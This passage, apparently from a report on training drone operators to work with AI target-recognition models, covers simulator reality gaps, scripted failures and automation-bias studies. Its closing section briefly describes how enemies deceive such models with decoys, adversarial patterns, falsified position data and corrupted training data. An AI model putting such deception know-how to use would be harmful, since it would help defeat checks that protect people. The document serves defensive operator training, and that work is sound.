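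Rendering and recognition together have to run at the weapon's speed. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports timings for a miniature self-driving car whose camera delivered a frame every 50 milliseconds. The simulator took about 12.5 milliseconds to draw a frame and the driving software took 15 to 20 to process it, so the system kept up. A detailed thermal scene may take much longer to draw. If the simulator draws only every second frame, vehicles move twice as far between frames, and the tracking software may lose some that it would follow in the field.

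The processor can also affect the results. Drones often carry a compressed version of a model, which uses less precise numbers than the original. A box that scores 0.51 on the supplier's computer may score 0.49 on the drone and fall below a threshold of 0.5. Training centres would probably prefer ordinary computers because they cost less. Developers can test this substitution by running the same recorded frames on an ordinary computer and on the drone's processor, then comparing the boxes.

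A trainer that contains the fielded model needs as much protection as the weapon. An enemy who stole one could test thousands of camouflage patterns against the model without flying a mission. The army could keep the model on a guarded server that receives frames and returns only labels, but anyone who saw the trainees' screens or the exercise logs could still learn what the model misses.

The army also needs the supplier's permission to copy the model, feed it rendered frames and record its scores. A contract that covers only the weapon may not include that permission. A supplier who refuses might offer a stand-in trained on similar data. This would protect the original model, but the stand-in could make different mistakes.

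### Failures nobody scripted, and two ways they mislead

The main attraction of rendered imagery is that developers can search for the model's errors instead of guessing them. In 2022, *Validation of object detection in UAV-based images using synthetic data* used game-engine images to look for the conditions beyond which object detectors quickly lose accuracy on drone images. A training team could fly a simulated drone around a tank overnight, covering every angle and distance, and give the instructor a list of the views that produced wrong labels.

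The errors also depend on what the operator does. An operator who doubts a label can circle the vehicle, and the label may change with the viewing angle. A designer who scripted the error would have to anticipate that manoeuvre and decide what the model would do.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and describes two ways simulated tests mislead. A simulator causes "false alarms" when it shows failures that don't occur in reality, and "false confidence" when it hides failures that do. Operators trained on a simulator that causes false alarms learn to reject the recognition model's good labels, and those trained on one that causes false confidence learn to accept labels in conditions where the model fails.

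Training with the real model may give operators more false confidence than training with scripted errors. Operators who know that an instructor wrote the machine's errors have some reason to expect different ones in the field. But if operators have watched the actual model find every tank in simulated snow, they have what looks like direct evidence that it works in real snow.

### The same car in a real room and in simulation

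The miniature car provides some of the clearest evidence that both problems occur. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran it around an indoor track with obstacles and built a simulated copy of the car and the room. One version of the driving software was a neural network that steered from camera images and, like many fielded recognition models, had learned only from real footage. The other found obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with light, and grouped the measured points by a written rule.

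The researchers compared driving the real car normally, simulating everything, driving the real car on simulated sensor data, and driving it on real sensor data with virtual objects blended in. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Software and course | Real | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Real sensors, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 0 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
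| Lidar system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

The simulator greatly understated the network's performance on the harder course, where the network actually worked, and showed it performing perfectly in the unfamiliar room, probably because the simulated surroundings hid the visual change that caused its real errors. A developer couldn't have corrected both problems by making the whole simulation slightly harder or easier.

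To find the cause of the lidar failures, the researchers gave the planning software the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all eight runs, which suggests that the fault was in the sensing rather than the steering or brakes. The simulated lidar data had been too clean to reproduce the problem.

One of the two failures with simulated sensors was at a different obstacle, and the other was a lane departure in a different part of the track, so neither counts as a partial success. For robots, *WorldFailBench* (2026) distinguishes failures that the simulation preserves from those of the wrong type or at the wrong stage of the task. An operator's trainer needs the same distinction. If the real model misses a tank under trees and the simulated one misses a tank on a road, the number of misses matches, but the operator learns to expect misses in the wrong place.

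These results come from a few runs with a toy car. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as three failures to none about one time in ten, but it is much less likely to produce five to none. Larger comparisons of this kind are scarce. In the review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found only eight that reported pass/fail rates or how often a driver had to take over. Only one compared how people behaved in simulation and in a real vehicle, which is the comparison that matters most for a training simulator.

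A simulator approved for another purpose still needs to be tested with the recognition model. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of people who test self-driving systems at several companies, concluded that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. An army simulator that works well for teaching tactics may likewise be unsuitable for running a recognition model.

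### Similar scores, different errors

In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of disagreement between results on real and synthetic drone images. They ran four models on 76 real images of road debris and 200 synthetic ones, without adapting the models to either set. All four scored lower on the synthetic images but ranked in the same order, which might be good enough for someone choosing a model.

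The synthetic image set would not be good enough for training operators. One of the models, Rex-Omni, found about as many pieces of debris per synthetic image as per real image, but its false boxes rose from 1.9 to 10.2 per image. About 46% of its boxes were false on the real images and 81% on the synthetic ones. An operator who practised on the synthetic set would have learned to dismiss boxes that deserved a look. Some of the difference may come from the scenes, because the researchers collected the two sets separately.

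In a second test, on traffic, four other detectors all scored higher on the synthetic images, and the detector that did best on real images did worst on synthetic ones. No standard correction would fix both tests, because the synthetic images were too hard in the debris test and too easy in the traffic test. The effect also varied between models within the debris test, where the combined score for misses and false boxes fell by 0.076 for one model and 0.205 for another. This is a reason to be wary of a supplier's stand-in, which may react to rendered frames quite differently from the fielded model.

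*The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the question a military trainer faces. Researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO, with part of the funding from the Dutch defence ministry, ran unchanged detectors on real road footage and on simulated copies. On a forest road, the larger detector's average precision was 0.86 on the real footage and 0.88 on the copy, but it produced 1,022 false detections on the real footage and only 267 on the copy.

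The true gap is smaller, because the people who labelled the real footage left out some half-hidden cars, so correct boxes on those cars counted as false detections. The simulated copy also lacked some of the real cars. But anyone who checked only the average precision would have seen no problem.

The TNO team also built its own simulation of a road junction in Eindhoven. On real footage, the larger detector scored 0.79 by day, 0.76 on a dry night and 0.61 on a rainy night. In simulation it scored 0.73, 0.56 and 0.59. The rainy-night scores nearly agree, but the drop from the daytime score came from darkness in simulation and from rain at night on the real footage. Operators trained on this simulator would distrust the detector on dry nights, when it worked almost as well as by day. The real scores come from only 60 labelled frames per condition, all from one camera position, so scores on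 other nights might differ.

*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) gives an idea of how much missing clutter can matter. It trained a lidar detector on a simulated copy of a street and then ran it on real data. Two thirds of the detector's confident "pedestrian" boxes were on street clutter that the copy did not contain. A detector trained on real streets would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

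A model can give matching output for a real picture and a synthetic one while relying on different parts of each. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They changed each picture as little as possible until the model's output shifted by a set amount, and recorded where the changes fell. They made 2,880 comparisons, using 96 real driving scenes, ten image generators and three models. In 426 of them, the synthetic picture ranked well for appearance and for matching output, but the model had relied on different parts of the two pictures.

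The 15% share depends on how the researchers ranked the cases, so it isn't an error rate for other simulators. Their method for locating the important pixels is also imperfect, and for two of the three models a second method ranked the generators differently. The finding still matters for training. If a model recognises a rendered tank by its hull but a real one by the tracks it leaves in the snow, its labels agree until fresh snow covers the tracks. The model then misses the tank in the field but still finds it in the simulator.

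### Why most published results answer another question

Most research on synthetic military imagery involves training a model on synthetic images and testing it on real ones. A training simulator instead runs a finished model, often trained mainly on real images, on synthetic ones. A high score in the research setting doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour in the simulator because, as Zhi and colleagues put it, useful training data are not necessarily valid test data. A model trained on rendered tanks may have learned to ignore the rendering's oddities, but a fielded model is first exposed to them in the simulator.

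The best-known radar example is SAMPLE, the US Air Force's set of paired simulated and measured images. It is meant to help networks trained on synthetic data work on measured images, according to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) gives the usual split as 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing, across ten vehicle types. *IRASNet* (2024) lists 94.6% accuracy on measured images for an earlier network trained only on simulated ones.

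That figure probably makes the simulation look better than it is. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* points out that SAMPLE's makers shifted the measured images so that each vehicle lined up with its simulated twin. Doing this in the field would require already knowing what the vehicle was. The pairs also cover only a narrow range of angles. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio later added more measured images in *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* to test networks on unfamiliar objects and on variants of known vehicles. This makes the test harder, but it doesn't show whether a network's errors on simulated images match its errors on real ones.

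SAMPLE could help answer the trainer's question if researchers reversed the experiment. They would train a network on measured images, freeze it, run it on both images in each test pair and check whether it failed on the same vehicles in both sets. A network that was 95% accurate would make only about 27 errors on the 539 measured images, so the researchers might need harder images to learn much.

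Infrared research also mostly uses synthetic images to train models. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes a game-engine copy of a US dataset in which eight types of vehicle drive in circles 1 to 2 kilometres from the camera. The researchers adjusted the materials until the rendered vehicles were roughly as bright as the real ones, then trained a model on the images, as Eker and colleagues did with their converted photographs.

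### Two hundred paired scenes

A more direct test is to film and render the same scenes and compare the model's errors pair by pair. The team has to record the vehicles' positions, the weather and how recently each engine ran. It also has to use the same version of the model on both sets of images.

In an invented example, a team makes 200 pairs of frames, each pair showing the same scene, with one target, in a real frame and a rendered one. The model misses the target in 40 of the real frames and 20 of the rendered ones, including both frames of 8 pairs.

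| | Missed in rendered frame | Found in rendered frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in real frame | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Found in real frame | 12 | 148 | 160 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The simulator reproduces only 8 of the recognition model's 40 real misses (20%), and 12 of the 20 misses it shows are false (60%). Because it omits the other 32 real misses, operators would learn to trust the model where they shouldn't. They would also learn from the false misses to doubt it where it works.

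If the two sets of misses were unrelated, about 4 of the 20 rendered misses would still match real ones by chance, because the model misses a fifth of the real targets. The actual number was 8, and chance would produce 8 or more only about once in 40 such tests. This simulator therefore provides some information about where the model fails, but not much.

The simulator looks better when judged only by averages. The model finds 80% of the 200 real targets and 90% of the rendered ones, so a developer might decide that the simulator is slightly too easy and add haze until the model misses 40 rendered targets too. Both averages are then exactly 80%. But with 40 misses in each set, chance alone would give 40 × 40 / 200 = 8 targets missed in both. If the overlap is still eight, the simulator matches the average but is no better than chance at predicting which real targets the model will miss.

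*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) notes that image-quality scores measure how similar two pictures look, which doesn't establish that a model will process them the same way.

The team should also break down the misses by condition. Suppose 10 of the 40 real misses happened at long distance and 30 in snow, and all eight shared misses were at long distance. The simulator would then reproduce 80% of the long-distance misses and none of those in snow. An instructor might use it to teach the effect of distance but would need another way to teach the effect of snow.

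Although the test used 200 scenes, the 20% figure is based on only 40 real misses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 35%. The real model's results may also vary between flights, because the light and the camera's noise change. Filming each scene twice would show how closely the results of two real flights agree. If the flights share only 28 of 40 misses, the team can't reasonably expect the simulator to match more than about 28.

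The same method works for false labels, provided the team copies the rocks, sheds and wrecks as well as the vehicles. A false "tank" should count as reproduced only if the same object causes it in both frames.

When there is no real footage to pair with a rendered scene, developers can run the scene in several simulators and check whether the model fails in all of them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it appears in all three of its simulators. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), failures on which two simulators agreed were the better predictor in four cases out of six, though the reference was a digital twin, not a real car. Agreement can help weed out false misses, but it can't reveal a real miss that no simulator reproduces, such as one caused by a kind of mud that nobody has modelled.

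### Using real recordings, real sensors or real flights

Developers don't have to render the whole scene. The alternatives differ mainly in which errors they preserve.

| Method | Errors it can reproduce | Errors it tends to lose or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rendered scenes | those caused by angle, distance and partial cover, if the rendering is good enough | those caused by unmodelled clutter, texture, heat or weather |
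| Replayed recordings | misses, false labels and flicker in the recorded conditions | those on views that the camera never recorded |
| Altered recordings | false labels on real backgrounds, and some misses against real clutter | those that depend on the inserted object's heat, shadow or edges |
| Synthetic signals fed to a real sensor | those caused by the lens, detector or gain control | those caused by details missing from the artificial scene |
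| Live flights | any that the day's targets and weather provoke | rare ones, and those involving vehicles the army can't obtain |

Replaying raw sensor recordings through the fielded model is the simplest way to show operators the mistakes it makes on real scenes, such as labeling rocks as vehicles in a snowy landscape. Someone still has to establish what was in each scene, or the instructor won't know which labels are wrong. The team should also avoid footage that the supplier used to train the model, because the model will probably perform better on it than on new footage.

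Operators can't steer the drone in a replayed recording. If they want to see a suspected bus from the side and the original drone flew straight on, the recording has no side view. Replay is therefore better for practising how to judge labels than how to gather more evidence. Crews may also remember the clips, as Patriot crews did with their scenarios.

Altered recordings allow more variety. A developer could insert a rendered tank into real footage of a snowy field and keep the real clutter. The miniature car's results support this approach, since blending virtual objects into real sensor data reproduced the real failure rate in all three rows of the table. The software laid the rendered object over the real picture for camera images, and for lidar it kept the closer surface at each point, real or virtual.

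Even with a real background, a recognition model can behave differently on synthetic images than on real ones. Zhi and colleagues used synthetic debris images that an AI image generator had made by editing real drone frames. All four models drew more false boxes on these images than on the unedited real set, and the editing may have changed more than the debris. In a thermal image, an inserted tank should warm the ground beneath it and fade at the same hour as its surroundings. If it doesn't, the model may find it more easily than it would find a real one.

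Feeding synthetic signals to a real sensor tests parts of the weapon that the other simulated methods may bypass. An infrared projector aimed into the camera can show what happens when a simulated fire upsets the gain control, but the fire and its surroundings are still rendered. Of the 235 studies in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 11 used equipment that stimulates sensors and 3 used chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray. A chamber puts real water in front of a real camera, but only over the length of the building, whereas a drone may look through kilometres of rain.

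Live flights avoid the rendering problem, but they can't produce snow in summer or an enemy launcher that nobody has captured. They also supply the footage the other methods need. A unit that stores the raw frames from every flight, along with the true positions of the vehicles, can replay the model's mistakes to the next crew and use the same frames to check the simulator.

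## Scripting machine failures into exercises

Live flights and recordings contain only the mistakes that the recognition model happened to make. If a lesson needs the model to label a bus "tank" while the operator is answering the radio, the exercise designer usually has to script it. A script can give every trainee the same error under the same conditions, and psychologists have used this to test whether practising with failures helps.

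### Building one failure

A script can introduce the error at several points between the simulated scene and the operator's screen.

| Where the script acts | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Display | changes the label on a bus to "tank" | the map and the fire order may still say "bus" |
| Model's output | deletes the box around a launcher before other software receives it | the designer has to decide how the error behaves as the view changes |
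| Model itself | swaps in a version trained without pictures of snow | the instructor can't predict every error |
| Scene | parks a bus where tests show that the real model mislabels it | the model may label the rendered bus correctly |

Changing the model's output suits most lessons, because the same error then appears in the map, the tracking software and the fire order. The scripted label should change with viewing angle as the real model's labels do in test data. If a mislabelled bus keeps its wrong label from every side, trainees learn that circling is a waste of time. If the label always becomes correct, they learn to trust any label that stays the same on a second look.

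Complacency sets in when other tasks compete for attention, so an error in a quiet moment is a weak test. The script can include a dozen correct labels and a radio call before the system mislabels a bus. If the error always comes at minute twelve, crews will soon tell each other when to expect it.

Trainees also need a fair chance to catch the error. If the system labels a bus as a tank, the bus might have a row of windows, the map might show a depot, or a neighbouring unit might know about an evacuation. The same clues should sometimes appear around correct labels. If every false tank stands near a depot, trainees will learn to reject anything near a depot, so some runs should place a real tank there.

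One fault may produce several symptoms at once. Van Paassen (2024) describes this happening when MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, failed. The instrument faults that triggered MCAS also set off a series of alarms, so the pilots were already diagnosing other problems when the software began to misbehave. If a failing drone camera would blur the video and disrupt the labels, the script should include both.

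Wahl, who studied the training of ships' officers, argues that simulators should include mundane tasks and minor deviations as well as dramatic failures, so that people learn to contain errors early. For a drone operator, a minor deviation might be a tracking box that drifts off a truck and settles on the shed behind it.

Instructors can say nothing about failures, warn that the model may be wrong, describe a particular weakness, or announce that a run contains an error. An announcement helps when trainees are first learning what an error looks like, but it makes them spend the exercise searching for one. In later runs, instructors can leave errors unannounced, having warned trainees at the start of the course that this will happen. Without any warning, trainees may dismiss a false label as a bug in the simulator.

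The debrief is especially important for omission errors, because an operator who flew past an unmarked launcher won't know it was there. The instructor can replay the frame, point out the launcher, and show what other evidence was available and when. The instructor should also explain why the model makes this error, when it identifies the same object correctly, and how often the error happens in the field. Without the field rate, trainees may assume the weapon fails as often as it did in the exercise.

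### Two missed alarms in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a test, at the Berlin Institute of Technology, of whether experiencing failures in training works better than hearing about them. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a response. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at unpredictable moments.

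A missed alarm in this task resembles a tank with no rectangle around it, and a wrong diagnosis resembles a bus labelled "tank".

All the students first spent a session of about four hours learning to find faults without the aid. On another day they learned to use it, and the researchers warned everyone that it could fail and needed checking. The aid then stayed silent during two of the ten training faults for half the students and handled all ten correctly for the rest. The students whose aid failed wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done.

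The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| Error in the test | Students who had only a warning | Students who had also met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the next missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

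Most of the students who had only been told about failures overlooked the first one, so the warning alone did little. That failure then seems to have taught them what the others had learned in training, and the gap between the groups closed. An operator who learns this way in the field may fly past a real launcher, so it is better for the first failure to happen in a simulator.

The groups were very small, with 23 students in total after the researchers excluded one who had not followed the instructions. The percentages fit 8 of 10 warned students against 2 of 11 experienced ones at the first miss, so the counts seem to omit two students. Even so, chance would produce a difference that large in the expected direction less than 1% of the time.

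In the two minutes before a fault, while the aid was silent, the students who had experienced missed alarms looked up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. But when the aid offered a diagnosis, both groups checked only about 60% of the relevant readings. These results are better evidence of a narrow training effect than the equal error rates at the end, because by then the warned students had also experienced two missed alarms.

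In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students trained with an aid that gave wrong diagnoses instead of missing alarms. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they didn't monitor the system more when the aid raised no alarm. In both experiments, students who experienced a failure in training became more careful about that kind of failure.

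The effect of training was also narrow after a longer delay. In a later experiment on a simulated process plant, 45 people trained for three and a half hours and took a test a week later. Those who had trained with faults that the automation missed were very prone to automation bias when it gave a wrong diagnosis.

### Looking without seeing

Teaching operators to check more often may not be enough. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 42 students one of three versions of an automated aid for diagnosing faults. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong, and 18 of the students followed the wrong diagnosis. Of another 14 students who worked without an aid, only one misdiagnosed the same fault.

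Eleven of those eighteen had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but had spent no longer on each than usual. The students who caught the error had slowed down. The researchers suspected that some people were looking at the evidence without taking it in.

They tested this in a second experiment with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. For all the students, it then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. The researchers told everyone to expect five blocks of work but ended every session earlier, so that nobody could guess when the end was near.

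| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No error at the start | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One error at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, seeing one early error cut the share of students who followed the final error from about 20% to 4.5%. This is the most encouraging result for scripted failures, because it concerns commission errors, which practice with missed alarms had not reduced. But nearly all the benefit appeared when the final error came after 5 correct diagnoses. After 20, the difference was three students against two, which is no evidence of protection, and a drone operator may see hundreds of correct labels between errors.

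The students' checking is more encouraging. In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, students who had met an early error kept opening about 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. They needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain the trust they had lost, but they didn't check less as it returned, and they didn't take significantly longer to respond. A good exercise should leave operators with this habit of checking the aid while continuing to use it.

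After each student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed, and four of the other five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because every student had passed a 45-minute fault-finding test beforehand, according to Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's earlier account of the experiment, *Misuse of automation*.

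An instructor could use the same technique. If an operator zooms in on a bus and still accepts the system's label of "tank", the instructor can blank the screen and ask how many windows the vehicle had. An operator who never zoomed in needs to learn to check, but one who zoomed in and can't answer needs to practise comparing the picture with the label. A log of clicks and camera movements would show only that this operator had zoomed in.

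Learning to work without the machine also matters. The Berlin students could judge the aid because they had spent hours finding faults themselves. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's warning that automated equipment is often a poor setting for training, and they ask whether Patriot operators should first learn on something less automated. Operators who have only seen labeled vehicles may not recognize a tank in infrared when the label is missing or wrong.

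### Failures that trainees have not practised

If the Berlin results carry over to weapons, a course that shows operators only false detections of tanks may do little to help them find tanks the system has missed. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover each function of the automation and the ways it can fail. For a drone, that would mean scripting errors in detection, labelling, tracking and confidence scores.

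The researchers saw some benefit in this narrowness. People can distrust one function without distrusting the whole machine, which calibrated reliance requires. An operator should be able to doubt a model's labels in snow and still use its tracking.

Covering every function was feasible in Berlin because the aid had so few. It either detected a fault or didn't, and its diagnosis was either right or wrong. A recognition model's label can be wrong because of the angle, the background, the heat of an engine or something nobody has noticed. The experiments don't show whether someone who has learned to catch mislabelled buses will also catch mislabelled wrecks. The practice may transfer because both are labelling errors, but the clues are different.

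### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Manzey, who wrote the review with the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, also ran the experiments with the most encouraging results. He and his Berlin colleagues wrote in 2012 that direct experience of failures "may provide an effective countermeasure".

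The two positions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". About 18% of the students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked one, and 2 of the 44 who had met an early wrong diagnosis still followed the next. The Berlin results also support the review's conclusion about instructions, since a general warning had little effect. But training can still help. Reducing commission errors from 20% to 4.5% would matter a great deal to the people on the bus, if the effect lasted.

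The main uncertainty is whether the effect lasts. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they compressed into hours what normally develops over months or years. Their participants were also students working in a laboratory rather than under fire.

People who know the job well still make mistakes when newer AI aids are wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the others about 76%. When the AI gave only written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. People who saw no AI suggestions did better on the same questions. Nobody in the experiment practiced with AI errors, so it doesn't test scripted failures, but it suggests that skill in the task is not enough. Experienced image analysts would also need practice with the model's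 errors.

### Faults that nobody can script

The engineer Jens Rasmussen raised a more basic objection, that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Hawley and colleagues cite his further points that instructors may be able to predict a fault without knowing how the system will behave when it happens, and that an abnormal event becomes routine when repeated in training.

All three apply to recognition models. Nobody could have scripted the failure with the 4th Infantry Division's hulks before someone noticed that the model had learned to recognise derelict vehicles. Engineers may expect a cracked lens to cause trouble but not know whether boxes will vanish or appear in the wrong places. If exercises keep using a mislabelled bus, trainees will learn to look for buses.

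One reply is to vary the failures so much that trainees can't memorise them. Trainees might see a false tank one week, then an unmarked launcher, then a track that jumps between trucks. They would respond to each in the same way, by looking for evidence that doesn't come from the model. This is a sensible way to run a course, but the Berlin experiments don't support it directly, because none of them trained people on several kinds of failure and then tested them on a new one.

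Another reply is to teach operators why the system fails. Hawley and colleagues cite work by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder, who found that people can manage imperfect automation if they know beforehand what kind of errors it makes and why. Lee and See likewise recommended teaching how reliable the system is, what makes it fail and how the situation affects it. An operator who knows that the model learned mostly from side views of tanks in summer can expect errors when tanks are seen from overhead or in snow, even if no exercise has included those conditions.

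This reply seems the strongest for learned models, because one cause can explain errors that nobody has listed. But it depends on the supplier being willing to describe the training data, and nobody can identify the cause of some errors. Hawley and colleagues also doubted that even well-prepared operators could always adjust their trust to the situation in this way.

General rules may help where causes are unknown. Sauer and colleagues describe heuristic rules as short, precise instructions that help people generate and evaluate actions when no established procedure fits. For example, a rule might require drone operators to name one fact about a target that the model did not supply before they accept the model's label. Dekker argues similarly in *From threat and error management to resilience* that training can't cover every variation of every problem, so it has to prepare aircrew for problems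 that nobody can yet describe.

Unannounced events, which the Defense Science Board recommended after the Patriot shootdowns, address the part of Rasmussen's objection about routine. They work only while they remain surprising, and crews tell each other about them. A training centre therefore needs a large stock of failures and has to stop using those that crews have learned about. It could find new ones by running the fielded model on many rendered scenes.

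### What a high error rate teaches

Exercises are short and good models are rarely wrong, so designers are tempted to make the simulated model fail too often. Suppose an operator judges 60 labels in a session. If 2% of labels are wrong in the field, a realistic session contains about one error, and about 30% of trainees will see none. If the designer raises the error rate to 20%, the session contains about twelve.

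The higher error rate gives trainees far more practice, but it changes what they should conclude from an ambiguous picture. Suppose a blurred shape marked "tank" is three times as likely to appear when the label is wrong as when it is right. If 20% of all labels are wrong in training, the chance that this one is wrong is 43%. If only 2% are wrong in the field, it is about 6%. An operator who still rejects such labels in the field will nearly always be rejecting real tanks. Under a heavy attack, that could be as dangerous as accepting a wrong label.

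People do respond to the error rates they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

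Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on that rate. By that standard, people who saw one failure in ten trusted the tool much too little, though some may have doubted their own ability to write the instructions it needed. Whether the failures came on the simplest diagrams or the most complex made no significant difference. If operators also notice the frequency of a model's failures more readily than the kinds of case in which they occur, the debrief will have to point out those cases.

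Designers also face a limit on how far they can raise the error rate. Hawley and colleagues report that Wickens and colleagues found automation that was right less than 75% of the time to be worse than none. In an exercise with 30% errors, trainees might reasonably decide to ignore the model, which is a bad habit to bring to a weapon that is right 98% of the time.

The Berlin training also used a high failure rate, with the aid missing two of the ten faults. Neither Berlin paper reports how often students rejected correct diagnoses afterwards, so the benefit may have come with some unmeasured distrust. In the 2012 experiment, trust slowly recovered as the aid kept working, which suggests following an exercise full of errors with a longer one at the real failure rate.

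Research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, has found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When an exercise sets wrong labels at a realistic rate, such as one in fifty, an operator may therefore overlook them despite knowing what to look for. In laboratory searches, short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback have helped people keep finding targets once they became rare again. This is another reason to combine exercises that use realistic failure rates with exercises in which failures are frequent, although nobody appears to have tested the combination on weapon operators.

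A long exercise at the real error rate can be practical. If the rate is 2%, an operator has to judge about 600 labels to see twelve errors, which takes three hours and twenty minutes at twenty seconds per label. At 0.1%, it would take about 67 hours. A National Academies presentation describes failures that rare as "black swans", which a typical user never encounters. Operators will probably see such failures only if someone scripts them, and instructors should tell them how rare the scripted failures are.

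Designers can sometimes get more errors without inflating the error rate, by choosing conditions in which the model fails more often. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor several displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. A drone exercise could vary reliability with the weather instead. If a model mislabels 20% of vehicles in smoke and none elsewhere, sixty labels in smoke would contain about twelve errors, and sixty in clear air would contain none.

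## Training operators to notice enemy deception

A model's ordinary errors depend on factors such as weather and viewing angle, which are unrelated to the enemy's plans. An enemy who knows what the model gets wrong can cause an error on the target that matters most and repeat it until operators adapt. The error rate measured in tests is therefore a poor guide to how often the model's labels will be wrong when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

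Some deception, such as a good inflatable tank, fools both people and models. A pattern designed to fool a particular model may not fool a person, who would see a car with something odd on its roof. If the enemy tampers with the data or software, the picture may look completely normal. The operator's clues differ in each case, and each could also have an innocent explanation.

| What the enemy does | What the operator may notice | Innocent explanation |
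|---|---|---|
| Sets up a decoy tank | no wheel or track marks, no movement, heat in the wrong places | a real tank that has been parked for days |
| Covers a vehicle with a pattern designed against the model | a plainly visible vehicle with no box, or a box that comes and goes as the drone circles | an ordinary miss |
| Falsifies position data | a truck in the middle of a lake, or moving at an impossible speed | a delay between the picture and the position data |
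| Corrupts the training data | a confident label on an object that looks wrong | an ordinary labelling error |

### Decoys that fool people too

Decoys are common in Ukraine. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that unarmed decoys made up half of the drones in Russian swarms. These decoys look much like armed Shahed attack drones on radar and cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand dollars. Russian forces have also reportedly placed mannequins in trenches to fool Ukrainian drones (Miller, 2026, *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*).

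Maurin worked in a command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys. He has seen deception work on people, but describes its effect on automated classifiers as proposed rather than observed. He expects a model trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known decoy. The model could then be right about a decoy that still fools the operator, so operators shouldn't learn to overrule it whenever a target looks real to them.

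Two US Army exercises show that checking with a second sensor may not be enough to detect deception. In Louisiana, a brigade used electronic decoys to make it look as if two battalions were manoeuvring when only one was, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. The opposing force there simply fired at the signals it detected. At Hohenfels in Germany, the opposing force usually sent a drone or a scout to look first, so in January 2025 another brigade put inflatable howitzers next to its signal emitters, DefenseScoop also reported.

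According to The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* (2025), the opposing force at Hohenfels took a second look at a brigade's decoys and still fired at them three times. The second look failed because the brigade had prepared for it. The brigade's radars tracked the rounds, and the brigade "destroyed" the opposing force's guns with simulated return fire.

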